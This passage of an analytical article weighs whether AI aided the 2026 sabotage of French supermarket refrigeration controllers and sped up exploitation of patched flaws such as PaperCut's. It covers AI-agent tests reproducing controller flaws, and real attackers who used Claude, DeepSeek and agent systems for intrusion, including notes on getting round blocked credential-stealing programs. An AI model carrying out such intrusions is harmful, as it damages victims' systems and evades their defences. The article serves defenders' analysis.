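Chandrasekaran also suggested that the attack might have come from an experiment at an AI laboratory. He compared it to a breach of an Australian health department website the month before, which Rediff News attributes to OpenAI. He said this before France named Shahid Kaveh, the cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as the culprit. The idea now looks unlikely. Someone had switched off the temperature alarms, and a propaganda channel that France links to the unit was publicizing the attack by 13 October. Amir Preminger, chief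 technology officer of the industrial security company Claroty, told Infosecurity Magazine that nobody sets off a defrost by typing a wrong number. "Somebody needed to guide the exploit," he said. If France is right, the attack did not come from a laboratory experiment, though an Iranian unit could also have used AI.

At the supermarket near Bordeaux where attackers changed the freezer settings, a technician saw several settings change every second. A person using a control page could hardly work that fast, so a program probably made the changes. But it could have been a simple program that sent the same few commands to one device after another.

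The accused unit already had such programs. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) reports that Shahid Kaveh had held scripts for controlling Siemens and Rockwell industrial equipment since June 2024. In April 2026 the unit also searched on a large scale for Schneider Electric systems, including in France. According to UA.News, French intelligence says the group found refrigeration units with a tool that scans the public internet. The Siemens and Rockwell scripts show that the unit had experience automating this kind of work, but they were for other makes of equipment, so they don't explain exactly how the attackers controlled the fridges. A language model may have written some of the unit's programs, but the number of changes per second can't show whether one did.

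Katrien Eggers, spokesperson for Belgium's Centre for Cybersecurity, said the growing number of incidents worried her partly because of AI, which "can now be used to successfully exploit these weaknesses". She did not say that attackers had used AI to heat the fridges. There is good evidence for her claim about what AI can be used to do, some of it from tests on one of the Danfoss controllers.

### The 28-minute test

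In August 2026, two months before the attack, Claroty published a detailed analysis of three flaws it had found in a Danfoss controller, the AK-SM 800A. Danfoss had released patches for them in 2025. On 13 October, the day after the stores found their food spoiled, Claroty published a test of how quickly and cheaply an AI coding agent could reproduce the three flaws.

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, according to Zaltzman's *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (2026). Claroty gave the agent the flaws' public reference numbers, the general type of each flaw, a copy of the controller's software and some analysis tools, but not Claroty's own earlier research.

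The agent reproduced two of the flaws but at first got the third wrong, the one that let an intruder past the login. It followed a mistaken line of analysis until a researcher redirected it and supplied a better tool. It then reproduced the login flaw and combined it with another flaw to take full control of a controller in the laboratory. The whole process took about 28 minutes and cost about $6 in AI use.

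The $6 doesn't include the researcher's help, which was worth much more. Zaltzman says human expertise was needed to recognize the wrong results and ask the right questions. The person correcting the agent also worked for the company that had found the flaws, and someone without that background might have taken longer to notice the mistake, or missed it. But Zaltzman describes the model as relatively modest, and better ones were available by October. An attacker using one might have needed less help.

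Some news reports overstated the test. Pplware's *Frigoríficos de supermercados desligados! Claude replica ataque em 28 minutos*, from a Portuguese technology site, says in its headline that Claude replicated the attack and adds that nobody needs to be an expert to do the same. Claroty reproduced flaws it already knew about, on its own device, with an expert at hand. It did not claim to have repeated what happened in France, and Zaltzman calls the attackers' route there unconfirmed. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars* is more careful, noting that the test does not establish that the attackers used AI.

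### The blind test

Finite State, a company that analyzes the software inside connected devices, ran a harder test in which its agents examined an older, unpatched version of the same controller's software without being told about the three known flaws. Logan (2026), in *The Pain in the Cold Chain*, reports that the agents found two of them within hours: the login flaw and one that let an intruder run commands.

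An engineer set up the run and reviewed the results. The company then confirmed in a laboratory that an intruder could use the second flaw to run commands. It checked the login flaw only by analysis and did not carry out a complete attack. The agents missed the third and least serious flaw, and Logan says they were not set up to look for that kind of problem.

This is better evidence than Claroty's test of what agents can find by themselves, because nobody pointed them to the answer. But the engineers had chosen software they knew contained serious flaws. An attacker who uses agents on an unfamiliar device doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and may spend hours on false leads.

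### How much the tests say about France

The AK-SM 800A was one of the models attacked. Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés* reports that some of these controllers were hit because their owners had not installed the available updates, though Danfoss said most of the affected devices were older models. The tests therefore used a relevant machine, but it is much less clear that they used relevant flaws. On 21 October Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, ruled out the published flaws. Both companies had published their tests before then, when the government still blamed a flaw in Danfoss software. Flaws in a Danfoss product also can't explain how the attackers got into controllers sold under the Dixell brand.

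Claroty and Finite State both sell security products and published while the attack was in the news, so they have an interest in making the danger sound urgent. That isn't a reason to disbelieve their results, especially since both companies stated the main limits themselves. Logan writes that Finite State does not claim AI had a confirmed role in the French incident, and Preminger declined to link the flaws Claroty had found to the attack.

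Even a perfect test would not settle whether the attackers used AI against the refrigeration controllers, because it can only show that AI could have been used this way.

Other experiments suggest that $6 is at the low end. Forescout used AI to adapt an existing exploit from one industrial controller to another model by the same maker. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that this took eight hours and 32 minutes, cost about $536 and needed a lot of human help. That is roughly 18 times as long as Claroty's test and 90 times the price, though the job may simply have been harder.

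Both Danfoss tests involved flaws that people had already found, but AI can also find new ones. In a larger Forescout study, described in Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026), AI agents examined ten pieces of networking software used in industrial and medical equipment, among other products. After about ten hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of validation, the researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. However, the system missed 49 of the 82 known flaws that the researchers used for comparison. Some of the affected products no longer have a maker who could fix them, and owners of obsolete Danfoss controllers are in a similar position. This makes Eggers's worry reasonable, whatever happened in October.

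### The case that AI was unnecessary

Kevin Tellier, an engineer at Synacktiv, said a 15-year-old could have carried out the attack, and Preminger did not think it was sophisticated either. Cybersecurity specialists quoted by Politico Europe thought the attackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices that didn't need to be online, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*. If a control page is open to the internet and has a weak password, an intruder can get in without an exploit, so there is no need for an AI agent to find one.

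Shahid Kaveh had worked this way before. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* describes its 2023 attacks on American water facilities' controllers, which were reachable from the internet and in many cases still had default passwords. According to CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the unit also claimed a sabotage campaign in March and April 2026 whose targets included refrigeration equipment in Israel. People with that experience would not need a language model to learn that defrosting a freezer can ruin it.

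If the attackers used a software flaw, they also would not have needed AI to find it. Tellier told the news agency Anadolu that Synacktiv had reported similar flaws to Danfoss three years earlier, according to Yeni Şafak. More recently, Carlo Meijer, a researcher at the Dutch consultancy Midnight Blue, found six new flaws in the AK-SM 800A in under an hour by reading its software himself, according to Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login*. Meijer is a specialist and most people could not do this, but a state's cyber unit can employ specialists too. Finding a flaw quickly is therefore not a sign that someone used AI.

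All this means the attack can be explained without AI, but it doesn't show that the attackers didn't use it. People often use AI for easy jobs to save effort. The PaperCut attacker used agents even though the techniques were familiar and a capable programmer could have managed them alone. Someone with a list of weak passwords might still ask a model to write the program that changes the settings, or to explain the menus of an unfamiliar brand of controller. Most likely, people with experience of industrial equipment carried out the French attack by using ordinary scripts against badly protected devices, but whether AI helped write those scripts is unknown.

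### What evidence of AI use would look like

Evidence from the controllers is unlikely to show whether AI was used. A controller's log might record a login at 11 p.m. and a new defrost setting a second later, but the entry would be the same whether a person, a script or an AI agent had sent the command. If an intruder tried a command, got an error and returned moments later with a sensible correction, that could hint at AI, though a person with a well-written program can do the same.

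An attacker's working files are much better evidence. Researchers know a good deal about AI's part in the PaperCut attacks because the attacker left a server open with the agents' notes on it. A victim looking only at its own print server would have seen commands arriving but little to show what had produced them.

An attack on industrial systems in Mexico left a similar record. In January 2026 an intruder broke into a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. The company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials. VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* says the industrial security company Dragos then reviewed more than 350 items, mostly AI-written attack scripts and logs of the attacker's exchanges with the models. From these, Dragos determined that Claude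 did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote reports in Spanish.

An AI company's records can serve the same purpose. In 2025 Anthropic said it had caught a group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organizations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no such record with its maker.

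The best place to look for evidence of AI use in the French attack is the infrastructure where investigators found the traces of Farsi. If it also held AI agents' notes or conversations with a model, publishing them with dates that match the night of 11 October would provide strong evidence. A single script that looks AI-written would be weaker evidence, since people copy each other's code and a model's style is easy to misidentify. Scripts that the unit had already used in 2024, with only the addresses changed, would be evidence against AI use.

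## Is AI shortening the time between a patch and an attack?

AI probably shortens the time between a patch and an attack for some flaws, but nobody has measured by how much. Statistics on how soon attackers use new flaws are conflicting, and none separates AI-assisted attacks from others. Investigations of individual attackers better support a related claim, that AI lets one person attack more organizations with less work.

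### How the statistics are built

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, gives a mean time to exploit of about −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives figures for earlier years.

VulnCheck, a company that keeps a list of flaws attackers are known to have used, instead compares the timing of attacks with the day each flaw entered CVE, the public catalog that gives software flaws their reference numbers. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) makes this comparison for 884 flaws whose first evidence of attack appeared in 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) does the same for 495 flaws from the first half of 2026. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures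 how long a flaw takes to reach CISA's list of exploited flaws.

| Measure | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to first attack | Kutscher; Help Net Security | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| Share of exploited flaws used on or before publication day | Garrity; VulnCheck | 23.6% (2024), 28.96% (2025) | 23.43% (first half of 2026) |
| Median time from publication to VulnCheck's list | VulnCheck | 120 days | 80 days |
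| Median time to CISA's list | Rapid7 | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Mean time to CISA's list | Rapid7 | 61 days | 28.5 days |

Mandiant's figure is a mean, which can fall a week before the patch even when most attacks come after it, because one zero-day that attackers used for months can outweigh several flaws they reached days after the patch. Kutscher treats the figure much as if it described the typical attack, writing that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released".

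A single zero-day can make the mean time from patch to attack negative, even when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers use five flaws in a year. They first attack four of them 3, 7, 10 and 15 days after the patch, and the fifth is a zero-day they had used for 70 days before its patch came out. The five values add up to −35, so the mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate. The median, or middle value, is seven days after the patch, and an administrator who always patched within two days would have been in time for four of the five flaws.

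If the mean fell to −10.5 days the following year, nobody could tell from it whether AI was the cause. The mean would fall that far if AI halved the time attackers needed for the four patched flaws, which would leave administrators half as long to install patches. It would also fall that far if AI made no difference and the zero-day went unnoticed for 87.5 days instead of 70, in which case administrators would have as long as before.

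Help Net Security reports that the three flaws attackers used most in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days. According to TechRadar, Google recorded at least eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. AI may have helped attackers find some of them, but zero-day attacks begin before a patch is released, so the increase can't show that attackers are getting faster at using patches.

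The timing doesn't suggest that AI is the cause either. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, but 64 days of that drop had happened by 2024, a year before Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by AI. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. He also reports a much steeper fall in the time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing it to a second group. The gap was typically more than eight hours in 2022, and by 2025 the median was 22 seconds. The explanation is ordinary, since the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in.

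VulnCheck's percentages avoid the problem with the mean, because each zero-day counts once, however long attackers had been using it. They are also less alarming. Even in 2025, the first known attack came after publication day for about 71% of the listed flaws. The share of flaws attacked on or before that day fell back to roughly its 2024 level in the first half of 2026. If AI were helping many attackers find zero-days, this share should have risen.

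However, the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell by a third. Fewer attacks before publication and quicker ones afterwards are roughly what one would expect if AI were helping attackers to exploit n-days. But the measured period ends when evidence of an attack gets onto the list, so quicker reporting by security companies could produce the same fall.

The publication dates are also imprecise. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, that the reality is more complex than his method assumes. For example, a software maker may warn its customers days before the CVE entry appears. An attack between the warning and the entry would count as coming before publication, even though customers already knew about the flaw.

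Rapid7's figures depend on how quickly CISA updates its list and on which average is used. The latest mean is almost six times the median, presumably because a few flaws took months to be listed. Rapid7 attributes the faster pace to automation, AI and organized markets for stolen access, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of attacks on only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, Garrity says the evidence so far suggests that frontier AI models help defenders more than attackers in finding flaws. But the rate is about the same as the 1.4% that VulnCheck gives for flaws in general, which makes it less reassuring. It also doesn't show whether AI is shortening the time between a patch and an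 attack, because it covers flaws found with AI, often in order to get them fixed, and leaves out what attackers do with AI once a patch exists.

### PaperCut in 2023 and in 2026

A rougher comparison is with 2023, when attackers also broke into PaperCut customers' servers on a large scale and nobody reported the use of AI agents. The 2023 dates come from *Analyzing Post-Exploitation on Papercut Servers* (Lister, 2023), written for the security company Darktrace.

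| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut learns of the flaw | January | 26 August (UTC) |
| First patch | March | 27 August (UTC) |
| Widespread attacks | From mid-April | From 30 August |

In 2023, customers had between two and six weeks to install the patch before the attacks became widespread. In 2026, they had about three days before other attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on decoy servers, and less than five days before the AI agents' mass attack.

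The 2023 attackers had several aims. On 22 April Darktrace saw intruders trying to mine cryptocurrency on victims' servers. Two days later it saw others setting up hidden connections through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. At one organization, the activity ended with LockBit ransomware.

AI is only one of the differences between the two years. PaperCut learned of the 2023 flaw through the Zero Day Initiative, a program run by the security company Trend Micro that passes researchers' findings to software makers. PaperCut had about two months to prepare a patch, and Lister mentions no attacks before its release. In 2026 the attacks came first, so PaperCut had to warn its customers at once. Public analyses and a free exploit followed within days. Criminals had also learned in 2023 that PaperCut servers were worth attacking.

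Another attacker broke into watchTowr's decoy server about three and a half days after the first patch, so the gap between the patch and a successful attack would have been about that short even without the AI campaign. watchTowr reported no sign of AI in that attack, although the attacker could have used a chatbot to write the exploit without leaving a trace of it on the decoy.

The earlier zero-day attacks and the public analyses could account for most or all of the shorter gap in 2026, so the gap doesn't show that AI was responsible.

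### What AI-assisted attackers achieved elsewhere

The most relevant case is exploit_agent, a system built to turn new patches for popular web applications into attacks. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced its discovery on 16 November under the heading "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Ten weeks earlier, Google's researchers had written that they had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems of this kind, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

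The discovery shows that somebody had built such a system, but what the system achieved is much less clear. Google did not tie the stolen data on the server to the system's exploits. According to NDTV, it also did not name the operator or the victims, or say how many organizations the operator had attacked. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* says the files show an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, but not how many of them the operator got into. One file shows the system examining a WordPress plug-in, which doesn't prove that it attacked a site through that plug-in.

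In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, called exploit_agent the first example Google had identified of someone using language models to automate the whole process, from finding a flaw to exploiting it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her description covers the system's purpose but not how often it worked. It may have been a trial, since a comment in the operator's configuration file calls it a "pilot", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). News accounts of the report also don't give the time between the release of a patch and an attack by exploit_agent, which is needed to show that the system shortened that time.

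In July 2026 Unit 42 described the attacker who ran a DeepSeek model through Telegram. The attacker tried to break into more than 460 targets and stole data from three organizations. The attacker carried out all three thefts by hand, using conventional tools rather than the AI, and ran commands on 11 other systems the same way.

The AI's own attempts all failed. In a session on 7 May, it gave up on one program after finding that the only vulnerable copy had safe settings. It then chose a more widely used program, checked about 40 copies, found three that were vulnerable and could not get into any of them. It also exposed the attacker's files to the internet, which is how Unit 42 learned about the operation.

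Unit 42 thinks the AI failed narrowly and would probably have got into targets with weaker settings. It also says the AI did hundreds of hours of target research in minutes, but that estimate seems high for a search that ended with about 40 systems checked. The AI used exploits that other people had already published, so the case doesn't show how quickly it could have developed one from a patch alone.

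Anthropic's November 2025 case is older and harder to check. TechNadu reported that the company had blocked the accounts of the suspected state-backed group and warned that AI now made intrusions possible that once needed full teams. But Anthropic published no technical indicators, the traces other companies could use to look for the same attacker on their own networks. Independent researchers disputed Anthropic's report for that reason, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Anthropic had found the campaign by monitoring the use of its own models, so outsiders had little to examine.

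Researchers had much better evidence for a later campaign in Mexico, because they recovered the attacker's records. Check Point Research reports that one person broke into nine government agencies there between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code and an OpenAI model. The affected data included tax records and patient files. The breaches were serious, but Check Point does not present them as a rush to exploit newly patched flaws before the agencies installed the patches.

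### Reasons for doubt

Skilled people were already quick to find flaws and build attacks. Huntress rebuilt the PaperCut attack within a day of the first patch, and Carlo Meijer found his six Danfoss flaws in under an hour, without a patch to guide him. If an expert can do such work in an afternoon, an attacker who takes four hours with AI has not necessarily saved any time.

A fast attack is also not proof that the attackers used AI. Check Point describes attackers who used a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for running language models, within 12 hours of the public warning and with no published exploit to copy. The company takes this as a sign that attackers are building exploits directly from the text of warnings, and says that generative AI is speeding up such work. That may be right, but Check Point gives no evidence that these particular attackers used AI, and an experienced programmer could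 have built the exploit from the warning without it.

Much of what attackers produce with AI doesn't work. Two patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, came out on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of non-working exploits for the flaws then appeared online. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers blamed language models for them. Defenders still had to spend time checking each exploit, but attackers couldn't use them to break in.

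A working exploit still has to reach its target. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues that an AI agent can't reason its way past a control that blocks it. If a vulnerable server accepts connections only from inside a company's network, an outside attacker must first get into that network, however quickly the exploit was ready. Similarly, the DeepSeek attempts failed because the vulnerable copies had settings that kept strangers out.

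The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Check Point found that every AI-assisted operation in its review was discovered through the attacker's carelessness or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' defenses. Careful attackers who run their own models may never appear in such a review, so the known cases could understate what AI can do. They could also exaggerate AI's share of fast attacks, because a skilled person working without AI leaves no notes from AI agents for investigators to find.

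Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection against the danger they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the threat alongside the company's product, Google AI Threat Defense. Unit 42's account of the DeepSeek attacker ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says defenders must adopt their own AI agents or risk falling behind.

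Not all of the companies' conclusions are alarming, though. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, but its latest figures weaken the most dramatic claims about AI. Hultquist says attackers are mostly not using groundbreaking new methods. Some warnings also come from organizations with nothing to sell, such as the FBI, which warned on 13 November that attackers had been using a free AI attack system since at least August against targets that included banks, governments and hospitals.

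### More victims for each attacker

The best reply to these doubts is that, although an expert could already turn a patch into an attack within hours, AI may let one person handle more flaws and targets at that speed.

Suppose a skilled team can build an exploit within a day of any patch, but has time to do this for only 10 products a year. If AI agents let the team cover 30 products, its fastest time is still one day. But users of the 20 additional products, who might previously have had weeks to install a patch, now have only a day.

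Eurasia Review makes a version of this argument in the body of its article, saying that people still choose the objectives but can now delegate more work between decisions. The evidence fits this more modest claim better than the one in the article's key points, which describe the interval as "collapsing".

According to the records from Mexico, the attacker gave 1,088 instructions and the AI carried out 5,317 commands, about five per instruction. Check Point concludes that AI lets one operator do what used to take an advanced team. In another case, which Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used AI to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and similar secrets in less than six hours. Help Net Security reports that the AI handled the scanning and fixed problems as they arose.

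Attackers could reach large numbers of victims with ordinary programs before AI. Check Point describes a scanning system behind more than 900 break-ins, whose operator used Claude Code in a supporting role, to understand and repair the scanner's code and to decide which victims were most valuable.

Finding out why an exploit had failed used to be the harder part to automate, and Blackpoint Cyber credited AI with doing that work in the PaperCut campaign. TrustedSec, though skeptical, makes the same point more generally. It expects most attempts to keep failing, but thinks failure matters much less when trying again takes almost no effort.

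The usual statistics would not show this kind of change because they count flaws rather than victims. PaperCut's time to exploit was already negative when the attacker using AI agents started work, so the 440 compromised instances that followed did not change it. VulnCheck's percentages also give a flaw with one victim the same weight as a flaw with hundreds.

If AI let attackers take on many more flaws, the number of exploited flaws should rise, but by the middle of 2026 it had not risen much. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, about 12% more than half of its total for 2025. They made up 1.4% of all newly published flaws, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Help Net Security reports that, in Google's figures, disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. The two sets of figures may not conflict, since VulnCheck's stop at the end of June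 and Google's include the August surge.

Small organizations have the most to lose if this reply is right. In the past, a school with an unpatched print server may have been safe for weeks because skilled attackers had more profitable things to do, but an attacker who can leave the work to agents has less reason to ignore the school.

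## What would have limited the damage?

Preventing outsiders from connecting to the PaperCut server or the refrigeration controller would probably have prevented most of the damage in both cases, and owners could have done that without waiting for a patch. Security software and careful handling of powerful accounts also limited what the PaperCut attacker gained. The safeguards in American AI models made no visible difference, since the attacker used a Chinese one.

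### What held the PaperCut attacker back

The clearest success came on 1 September, when Cloudflare's web application firewall blocked an attempted break-in. This kind of firewall checks each request before it reaches a website and blocks those that look like attacks. GreyNoise does not say whether Cloudflare had added a rule for the PaperCut flaws or a general rule was enough. It describes only this case, so the number of other servers that firewalls protected is unknown.

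Security software on the servers stopped some intruders after they got in. PaperCut reports that in some break-ins the software blocked the intruder's next commands and cut the machine off from the network. It was less effective against the attacker who used AI agents. Blackpoint Cyber found notes recording that security software had blocked some of this attacker's programs for collecting credentials, along with ideas for what to try next. Later versions of those programs took a different approach. Blocking the programs gave victims some time, but that helped only if somebody saw the alert and acted on it.

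Restricted rights seem to have helped too. Windows refused permission in 19 of the 60 cases where the attacker could run commands but failed to create an administrator account. The owners of those 19 servers may have given PaperCut fewer rights than it has by default, though Blackpoint does not say so.

The attacker became domain administrator at only 12 organizations, partly because the attacker left many others alone. GreyNoise saw three ways of doing it:

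- Some victims had never patched two Windows flaws from 2021.
- Some ran PaperCut on the same machine that managed the organization's accounts, or under a domain administrator account. Whoever took over PaperCut there already had the rights needed.
- On other servers, the attacker found the credentials of a more powerful account.

Ordinary maintenance would have prevented the first two, but only if it had been done before the attack. At one American high school the attacker became domain administrator seven minutes after breaking in, and the fastest case took five. Few schools have anyone who could read an alert and disconnect a server that quickly.

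### Why closing the page works

The PaperCut attack began with a request sent over the internet to the server's web page. If a firewall accepts connections only from a list of trusted addresses, it blocks a stranger's request before it reaches PaperCut, so the stranger can't use the flaw even though it is still there.

PaperCut told customers to restrict access to the software's web pages before it had a patch to offer, and "even if you have not observed suspicious activity". Staff and students at home could lose access to those pages as a result. Customers could still leave Mobility Print, a separate PaperCut component, open to the internet because the flaws did not affect it.

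People who need to open a page from elsewhere can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them log in to a protected connection first. CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series*, an American government advisory about refrigeration controllers, recommends this but warns that VPNs can have flaws and are only as secure as the devices connected to them. The PaperCut attacker had already targeted products from Palo Alto Networks, Citrix and SonicWall, all of which sell firewalls or remote-access equipment. An organization that puts its print server behind such a product must also keep that product patched.

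Restricting access also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. A school that was broken into on 26 August and closed its page the next day would still have had an intruder on its server.

### The November proposals

Eurasia Review recommends measures to protect systems until a permanent fix is ready. Under its proposals, software makers would publish warnings that separate urgent temporary steps from later fixes, and large operators would decide in advance who can order an emergency restriction and which services must keep running.

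PaperCut's advisory did much of what the article recommends for software makers. The supermarkets would have found its advice harder to follow. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* reports that Coopérative U's chief executive said the chain's stores got their Danfoss system from refrigeration contractors, not directly from Danfoss. A store manager who heard about the danger at night might not have known how to cut the connection, or whether the contract allowed it.

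The article's second proposal is to give each remote user only the access the job requires. A contractor who monitors a freezer needs to read its temperature, but may not need to change it from outside the store. An intruder who stole a read-only password could see that a freezer was at −22°C but couldn't start a defrost. This would not have helped where the intruder had an administrator's password.

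Finally, the article says operators should check that recovery has worked, because restarting a machine doesn't prove the attacker has gone. Some of the early PaperCut intruders installed remote-access programs, which a patch would not remove. PaperCut therefore advises customers who suspect a break-in to wipe the server, rebuild it and restore a backup from before the suspicious activity. Blackpoint also advises them to look for new administrator accounts and replace any passwords stored on the server.

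Someone checking a fridge would need to put a separate thermometer in the food cabinet. Claroty had shown that flaws in one Danfoss controller could let an intruder turn off the cooling while the screen showed false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France*.

### Measuring from warning to protection

Eurasia Review's measure runs from a usable warning to a confirmed safeguard, and PaperCut's dates show how it works in practice.

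Suppose a school read PaperCut's warning on 27 August, restricted access that day and confirmed from an outside connection that the page no longer opened. It would have been protected against attacks from the internet within hours, four days before the AI agents' first victim and five days before the mass attack, even if it waited 14 days to install the fully tested release of 10 September.

A second school installed the first emergency patch on 28 August and left its page open. Its patching time of one day looks much better, but researchers bypassed that patch the day the school installed it. Installing the third patch the moment it came out on 1 September would have put the school only eight minutes ahead of the mass attack.

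The measure must include the check. If the first school had made a mistake in its firewall rule and never tested it, its record would look just as good while its server stayed open. The short interval also covers only attacks from outside. Someone already on the school's network might have been able to use the flaws for the full 14 days, so the school should report both numbers.

The measure is harder to apply to the supermarkets, because the answer depends on which warning one counts. CERT-FR's alert came on 12 October, after the food had spoiled, so it left stores no time to act. In Climate Control News in August, Claroty had advised operators not to expose such control pages to the internet. According to Diario TI's *Un ataque informático rompe la cadena de frío en supermercados de Francia*, a Danfoss bulletin in October 2025 had described attacks from 2022 on 16 supermarkets in Russia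 and 40 stores in Israel, and said the Israeli stores lacked proper firewall or VPN protection. A French store with an exposed controller had gone a year without acting on that bulletin.

### What faster patching costs

Installing every patch immediately could have caused other problems. PaperCut's emergency patches needed two revisions, and they disrupted SAML, a system that lets people use one login for many services. They also switched off a rarely used feature that looks up card numbers in an outside database. The program ignored those lookups without showing an error, and its settings page could still show the feature as working, so a copier at an affected organization might have stopped recognizing people's cards without the administrator noticing.

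PaperCut told owners of version 23 or older, who had no patch, to treat restricted access as essential until they could upgrade. It also offered emergency temporary licenses so that an expired license would not delay the upgrade.

These problems are a good reason to restrict access before patching. An organization that did so could wait for the tested release and update once. One that had to leave its server exposed still needed each emergency patch as it came out, because a broken login is much easier to repair than a stolen password database.

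Refrigeration systems are even harder to patch because, Logan says, a store can't casually restart the system that keeps its food cold, a chain may have hundreds of scattered sites, and many operators don't know which software they are running. He cites a median of about five days from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack, and an average of about 137 days to patch a critical flaw. The comparison is rough because it sets a median against an average, and because most of the data comes from office computers, which may be patched faster than refrigeration systems.

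An update can also change how a controller behaves. Danfoss warns that versions 4 and later of the software for its AK-SM 800A controller apply strong security settings by default, which can affect the upgrade. An operator would want to know before updating whether a contractor could still connect.

Some controllers can't be updated. Diario TI reports that the older AK-SM800 reached the end of its life in May 2021, and that patches for the newer model do not necessarily suit older ones. The security company IPinfo found 1,331 Danfoss control pages open to the internet in France on 6 and 7 October, just before the attack. According to *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*, 527 were for controllers Danfoss no longer supported, and only 195 had all the known fixes.

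Those 195 may not have been safe either. In remarks quoted by Tom's Guide, Vincent Strubel listed weak passwords as one of the failings. If the attackers got in that way, they could still have got into a fully patched controller with a weak password and a public login page. Claroty's Amir Preminger told Infosecurity Magazine that patching alone does not make it safe to leave a device on the internet.

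After the attack, most French owners chose to disconnect. Censys, a company that catalogs internet-connected devices, counted 1,825 Danfoss control pages in France on 11 October and 537 on 14 October, a fall of 71%. Patched and unpatched controllers disappeared at about the same rate, so owners were evidently taking them offline rather than updating them. Censys called this "probably the best choice". By contrast, in the six months before the attack, the share of fully updated French controllers in IPinfo's data had risen only from 14% to 24%. (The 24% appears to leave out the unsupported models, since 195 is 24% of the remaining 804.)

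Owners outside France reacted much less. In the same three days, the number of exposed pages there fell by only 17%, from 1,166 to 966. (Infosecurity Magazine reverses these numbers, but only this order fits its worldwide total for 11 October.) On 2 November attackers struck in at least ten other European countries. They may have chosen those countries for other reasons, but owners there had three weeks' public warning and a remedy that required no new software.

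### Official advice and binding rules

CERT-FR's alert starts with the same remedy, which is to take equipment off the public internet whether or not it has been damaged. Imaz Press' *Cyberattaque contre la chaîne du froid* lists the other steps. Operators should check every setting, especially the defrosting times, and restore remote access only through a secure VPN or a protected network. Accepting connections only from the contractor's addresses is a temporary emergency measure. Operators should also install the maker's updates and replace factory passwords.

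The alert also advises checking the insurance contract before cutting off the data that the refrigeration contractor receives. Imaz Press does not give the reason, but an insurer might require somebody to monitor the temperatures. Disconnecting a fridge from the internet can also leave nobody monitoring it overnight, so the store may need a local alarm or a person to check it.

If intruders have already changed a controller, CERT-FR advises resetting it to its factory state and setting it up again. The reset removes what the intruder left behind, but Tom's Guide quotes the agency's warning that an outdated device put back online would almost certainly be broken into again. Menow's *Frigos piratés dans les supermarchés* notes that restoring refrigeration and restoring security are separate steps. A manager whose food is thawing has a strong reason to stop once the refrigeration works again.

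The alert did little to help operators detect a break-in. Romania's cybersecurity authority noted that the alert named no software versions and listed no technical traces to search for, according to Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice*. The authority told operators to watch for unauthorized changes to settings and equipment behaving abnormally.

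Supermarkets don't have to follow CERT-FR's advice or the guidance that Eurasia Review recommends from NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's general guide to patching treats updates as preventive maintenance. Its separate guide for operational technology takes more account of safety and reliability.

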